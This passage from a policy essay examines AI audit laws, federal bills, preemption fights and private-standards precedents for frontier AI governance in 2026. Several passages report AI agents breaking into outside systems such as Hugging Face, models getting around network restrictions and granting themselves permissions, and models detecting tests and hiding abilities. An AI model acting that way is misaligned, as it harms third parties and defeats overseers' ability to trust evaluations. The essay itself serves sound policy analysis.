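Neither idea is in the law as enacted, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must work out how to designate "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must consider their staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and have a procedure for suspending those that fall short. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies will advise it on standards.

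No developer has to use one of these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can show a judge or jury that an approved verifier checked its work, and the other side can argue that the check was poor. This is a much weaker reward than immunity, but it is safer because a careless audit does not block the victim's claim.

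The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with Californian law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell such an audit without being on it. The auditor must:

- refuse work if it has a financial or other interest likely to impair its independence
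- not audit a system that it designed or operated
- keep staff off an audit if they held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months
- describe in its report what it could not examine and what evidence was missing
- keep its evidence for at least 10 years

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they work on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward may still be reluctant to offend the company. The law exempts licensed accountants from some of these rules if they follow their own profession's standards. It requires the auditor to give its report to the company, not to the public.

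Both laws let the company pay whoever checks it. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, which prevents the crudest kind of bribery. But a company can still choose its own verifier, which random assignment prevented in the Gujarat experiment.

Outside investigators can also depend on AI companies for computing power and models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack. Few outside groups could afford to examine the messages of 1,200 agents without such help.

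For now, SB 813 mostly prepares for duties that California has not imposed, though Sen. Jerry McNerney called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements and that more rules were likely to follow. If a later law requires audits, California will already have a list of auditors and some rules for them.

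### Competing bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, and the White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. There are several bills, which differ most on who sets the standard and who can stop a dangerous model.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours.

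Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee the same day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how it would work. The more a company earns and spends on AI, the more duties it has:

| Company | Size | Main duties |
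|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Also revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Let a licensed verifier assess its safety continuously |

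The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 53 in two ways. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days, so a company could no longer choose all of its own terms. The verifier would also have to judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of mitigation, which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

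That test is a real standard, but it is hard to apply. A verifier might have to compare, for example, the value of faster drug research with a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. Nobody can measure either very well, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million.

### Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's change of position

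Anthropic wrote its own bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents, protect whistleblowers and let registered outsiders evaluate them. Anthropic and others have already promised to do most of these things.

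The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which applies to companies that have very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. With those thresholds, outside evaluation would cover some companies too small to come under the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

But the draft gives the government much less power. Both proposals would apply to risks about as large as those SB 53 covers. Under either one, an evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it concluded that a model might be about to help someone release a virus.

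Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model provisionally, before the developer replied if the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The developer could challenge either in an expedited hearing and then in court. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving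 the model running.

Evaluators would not need a licence either and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Forest certifiers face the same pressure, but they need accreditation from a separate body.

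Bullock's overall view was milder. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, although weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, a harsh critic of the draft, also says its provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

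Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved rather than let an official act alone. In February the administration had banned it from the Pentagon, and in June the government had used export controls to make it suspend two of its most advanced models for almost three weeks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft would explicitly bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Still, the FRONTIER Act seems better suited to an emergency, because it lets the government act first and protects the developer with time limits and court review afterwards.

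Anthropic responded quickly to the criticism, calling its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The promise did not settle the argument about licensing or court orders.

OpenAI has moved further. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules. It may have concluded that some law was coming and that a single federal law would burden it less than a growing number of state laws. Its earlier lobbying in California is consistent with that explanation, but also with a sincere change of mind after the attack.

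### Attempts to displace state law

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The first recent attempt to preempt state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the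 commission has no authority to override state law.

The privacy group EPIC is probably right that an order or a policy statement can't repeal a state law, but pressure can still lead a state to weaken one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled.

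The same effect appeared in Utah, with a bill much closer to the AI commitments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary four months later.

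SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 have survived so far, but both leading federal proposals would have overridden much of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named all three state laws as targets. The bill would not have affected laws on child safety, on companies that only use AI, or on states' own purchases. Anthropic's draft was similar, but would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", but its critics did not think the draft was strong.

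Technology companies have a fair argument for a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says states may define the same product differently and small firms would suffer most from the confusion. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster use of AI, so the figure depends on that assumption. The concern about small firms applies poorly to SB 53 and similar legislation, whose main duties fall on very large developers.

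### The position in December 2026

The November elections changed who will write the federal law. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override only weaker state laws. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month.

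The revised bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor would leave Illinois's audit requirement in force if it were stricter than the federal one, but someone would have to decide whether it was. An annual audit by a fully independent auditor could be better or worse than continuous assessment by a verifier that the developer pays. Developers would still face different rules in different states, which is what they wanted preemption to prevent.

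Even with their new majorities, Democrats cannot pass a bill alone. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again in January.

At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one to be signed in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. He also said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session. Legislators there are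 considering whether to require audits and how to keep companies from choosing lenient auditors.

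## Which historical path do the AI commitments most resemble?

In 2022, the year before the first White House commitments, Graeme Auld and three co-authors asked how private rules for AI might develop alongside government. Auld had already helped to draw up the list of possible futures for certification schemes. In *Governing AI through ethical standards*, Auld, Casovan and colleagues describe three pathways:

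- **Oppose and fend off:** companies adopt private rules to keep the state from intervening.
- **Engage and push:** private bodies work with governments and press them to adopt particular standards.
- **Lead and inspire:** private bodies try to change how people understand the ethics of AI.

They placed AI ethics standards on the second pathway and thought this might favour whichever standards came first. Two of the four worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which certifies organisations under its own scheme, so they had some interest in that outcome.

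That judgment has held up fairly well for frontier safety, though it was about ethics standards in general. The companies' own safety frameworks became the core of California's SB 53 and shaped the EU's code of practice. Gupta (2024) gives an earlier example in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*. Developers routinely published model cards, which describe how they built and tested a model, and the EU's AI Act later mentioned them as good practice.

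But companies have also resisted government regulation, sometimes while engaging with government. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025 and for mandatory national rules in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports, but he signed it. The White House accord fits the first pathway best, since President Trump presented "self-policing" as an alternative to sweeping legislation.

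Auld and colleagues also expected "focusing events", sudden incidents that draw attention to a problem, to produce more private schemes. The accord and the Paris call both followed the break-ins of summer 2026 within four months. So did several bills in Congress, which makes it harder to say which pathway the incidents did more to encourage.

### Testing the five outcomes

**Niche survival** would need a strict standard with few members. The best candidate is embedded evaluation, which Anthropic has introduced with one evaluator and OpenAI in part. Other developers could choose not to adopt it. The safety frameworks as a whole do not fit, because most leading developers have one. A niche standard also needs somebody who will pay for strictness, as retailers do for forest certification, and it is not clear who would do so for AI.

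The White House accord is the strongest evidence for **weak institutionalisation**. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed with the administration on 3 December that they would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her company sells AI assurance. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, similarly thinks the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

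Responsible Care, the closest precedent, never led its members to stop production for weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work in 2026. Responsible Care also never let outsiders publish what they found inside a member company.

The texts of the promises show signs of **decline**, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI gave itself room to match a less careful rival. Legal risk could weaken them further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that breaks a published safety promise may have deceived its customers, so lawyers may advise vaguer promises, much as the fear of antitrust cases drove banks out of their climate alliance. But no developer appears to have left the accord,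 and the largest could not abandon their frameworks without breaking California law.

The most evidence supports a **hybrid arrangement**, in which companies and public authorities divide the work, as they already do in the EU and California. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) describes six cases similar to AI development, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering. Governments usually stepped in afterwards and codified the rules, though the sample is small and was chosen for its resemblance to AI. The main evidence against a hybrid is that public authorities have done little so far, and none has yet fined a frontier developer under the new safety laws. Reactor operators listened to INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could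 close a plant and had done so.

The evidence for **state takeover** is mostly proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

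The following observations, made by the end of 2028, would help to settle the matter.

| Outcome | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Niche survival | Two or three developers give evaluators employee-level access and the right to publish; the rest do not | Most developers grant such access, or the first ones withdraw it |
| Weak institutionalisation | Every accord signatory has an auditor, but no audit has delayed a release or tightened a limit | An auditor reports a serious failure and the developer holds back a model because of it |
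| Decline | Large developers leave the accord or let its controls lapse, and no law replaces them | All six signatories still pay for outside checks and publish the results |
| Hybrid arrangement | A public authority punishes a breach or rejects a framework, while companies or private experts still write much of the detail | Serious breaches come to light and no authority acts |
| State takeover | A public body sets the risk limits and can refuse a release | Developers still choose their own limits |

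### The EU, the states and Washington

In the EU, the commitments are already part of a hybrid regime, because developers propose their own risk limits and the European Commission can reject them. European standards bodies are also writing AI standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with parts of the AI Act, an arrangement toy makers already have. If the Commission began to set the risk limits itself, the EU would move towards a takeover.

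The California and New York regimes are hybrids in form, but much of their content is closer to weak institutionalisation, as if a law had required chemical companies to follow the Responsible Care plans they had written themselves. Illinois's audits will add an outside check from 2028.

More states may follow. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states. Opposition to federal preemption also crosses party lines. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. But Utah's failed bill shows that a state can still give way to the White House.

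At the federal level, the AI commitments most resemble weak institutionalisation for now. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The AI Responsibility Accord is also voluntary. On 4 October Trump created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its members are also considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. The report will be an early sign of whether the administration wants anything firmer. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act roughly as it stands, the federal arrangement would become a hybrid with a strong public side.

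### Are private standards the best available option?

Mueller and Yoo see four advantages in private standards. Private standards can compete, so companies and governments learn which ones work. The people who write them know the technology. Standards bodies can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, and a standard can apply in many countries at once.

They call this a "second-best" solution. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, precise and fast, but these aims conflict. Public consultation takes time, for example, and a precise rule goes out of date sooner than a vague one.

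Critics reply that the companies' commitments lack something more basic, which is accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the frontier developers' commitments, and finds that the commitments have the weakest institutional design. The paper uses a standard definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what an organisation did, that some body can make it explain itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help outsiders see what a company did and can ask it for explanations, but they can't impose consequences.

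Gupta makes a related complaint about consistency. Meta described the training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but not in the one for Llama 2, and no binding standard required it to.

Even with technical tools, there still needs to be a checker with some power over the company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a model does in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are dependable only if the company running the model cooperates, and a regulator needs them most when the company does not.

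Supporters of private standards have a good answer to part of this. Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model does not solve the problem. A model that fools METR could also fool the European Commission. One person made all the ratings, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot show whether the commitments score badly because of their design or because the systems are so capable. If capability is the cause, moving the checks to a public authority will not help much.

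It would help a little, though, because a public authority can act when the evidence is unclear. METR can publish its doubts if it suspects that a model hid its abilities during a test, whereas the Commission can demand documents and keep the model off the market while it investigates.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Mueller and Yoo defend standards that companies, researchers and civil society write together through an open process, which excludes a framework that one company writes and amends on its own. Their argument therefore supports something like the EU's code of practice much better than it supports the frameworks of Anthropic or OpenAI.

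Even open standards bodies may struggle with the most advanced models. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. The experts respected the large international bodies but said few companies adopt their AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping guidance. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, which people already understand fairly well, and work with newer, faster organisations on the "leading edge".

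The case study was about bias in language models, so its conclusion may not fully apply to catastrophic risk, but the division of labour seems sensible. A standards body could probably write good rules today for protecting model weights or reporting incidents, but it could not yet say how much help with a biological weapon is too much, because nobody has settled how to measure that help.

### Where the analogy breaks down

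Earlier private regimes differ from the AI commitments in at least six ways, which do not all push in the same direction.

The most encouraging difference is the small number of firms. The six executives who signed the White House accord could hold each other to account more easily than thousands of forest owners could, which favours a demanding club like INPO. But AI developers compete fiercely, whereas most reactor operators had local monopolies. With so few members, the arrangement could also collapse if one or two left, as the banks' climate alliance did after a run of departures.

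The AI commitments have no product label, and it is hard to see how one would work. A shopper can choose certified wood because each shelf comes from particular logs. But the risk from a frontier model depends little on who buys it, and a customer who switches to a safer model is still exposed to the risks from the others. This makes the commitments less likely to survive as a niche standard.

A third problem is that AI rules go out of date quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Utah's Doug Fiefia said at the December panel that Keith reported on. Several laws cover only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Ansari points out that developers can get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might then take only 10<sup>24</sup>, and those laws would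 not cover the model. The speed of change pushes governments to leave the details to private bodies, which favours a hybrid. It also helps weak rules survive, because a company can always argue that an inconvenient rule is out of date.

Much of the possible harm from AI falls on outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a product's users from those that hurt other people. Users can take their business elsewhere, which gives a company some reason to protect them. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in, so it could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different supplier. This lack of market protection pushes the AI commitments towards law. The older cases are still a fair guide on this point, because chemical plants and reactors also endanger their neighbours.

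Rivalry between states had little effect on forestry, because no government thought stricter logging rules would make it lose a war. With AI, both the United States and China have reasons not to slow their own developers. Neither signed the Paris call, published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Rivalry mostly favours weak rules, but it can also lead a government to take control suddenly, as when the United States used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two models.

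Finally, governments rely on the developers' expertise. That favours a hybrid over a full takeover, because officials who can't test a model themselves need somebody who can. It also makes capture more likely, because a legislator drafting a bill or an evaluator who needs computing power may have to seek help from the companies the rules are meant to restrain.

### Can insurers and customers supply the pressure?

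Insurers would be the most promising source of market pressure if they could afford to cover the risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance gives a company less reason to understate its risks, because somebody else has money at stake. Insurers already apply a little of this pressure. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that before selling a policy, they often run simulations to see how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit.

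However, the available cover is far too small for the potential losses. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more. Those insurers benefit from high estimates, but $50 million is only 0.5 per cent of even $10 billion. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

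Many insurers are preparing to stop covering generative AI under general liability policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that cyber insurers, by contrast, often cover AI explicitly, but with low limits. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 linked claims.

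David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, has suggested another way for insurance to strengthen the accord. If a company's internal team reports a safety problem and its directors ignore it, an insurer might refuse to cover them when someone sues. This could make directors take such reports more seriously, but it could also discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, does not think the market will solve this by itself. He proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual company they own together, like the one that insures nuclear utilities. An AI mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. The small number of firms would make it easier to set up, but it would still depend on a law that nobody has passed.

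Corporate customers have some influence but use it mainly to protect themselves. A supermarket chain can make its fish suppliers get certified because it buys much of the catch. Roberts and Ziosi note that companies in every sector use general-purpose models, so no single buyer has that power. A bank can ask its AI supplier to pay for any losses, and Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit, but such a contract compensates only the bank and not outsiders.

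Governments could do more as buyers by making an outside safety assessment a condition of their AI contracts, much as some governments have preferred certified timber. American states could do this even if Congress displaced their AI safety laws, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act did not affect their own purchasing. In the best-known use of this power so far, however, the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over limits the company had placed on military use.

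### Three Mile Island, Enron or neither?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Three Mile Island led the nuclear industry to set up a common inspectorate within nine months, and Enron led Congress to take over supervising auditors within eight months. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI industry has not set up a common inspectorate, and Congress has not passed a law. The accord's signatories will each hire their own auditor.

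The incidents have nevertheless changed the politics. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory rules, and the FTC is investigating. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed making developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. More than two dozen members of the House have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to advise Congress quickly when a system malfunctions.

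It is harder to tell how much voters cared. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, and people oppose data centres for reasons such as electricity prices. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* cites a Pew survey in which 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Without an earlier figure for comparison, this result doesn't show that the incidents caused the distrust.

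Investors seem untroubled by the model behavior Anthropic has disclosed. Bloomberg Law reports that the company's share offering drew orders for about six times as many shares as were available, although its prospectus describes models that got around network restrictions and gave themselves permissions.

The most likely reason for the limited response is that the break-ins are not known to have killed or injured anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. The United States did not require drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine until after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is one exception. Its leaders championed a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without one, and some AI developers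 now make a similar argument.

The better comparison may be the period after Enron's collapse but before the WorldCom scandal, which hardened the response in Congress. The AI break-ins happened during the companies' own tests and damaged confidence in those tests, as Enron's collapse damaged confidence in the accountants' peer reviews. Congress already has bills it could pass quickly after a second, worse incident. These include the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors published their first draft in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.
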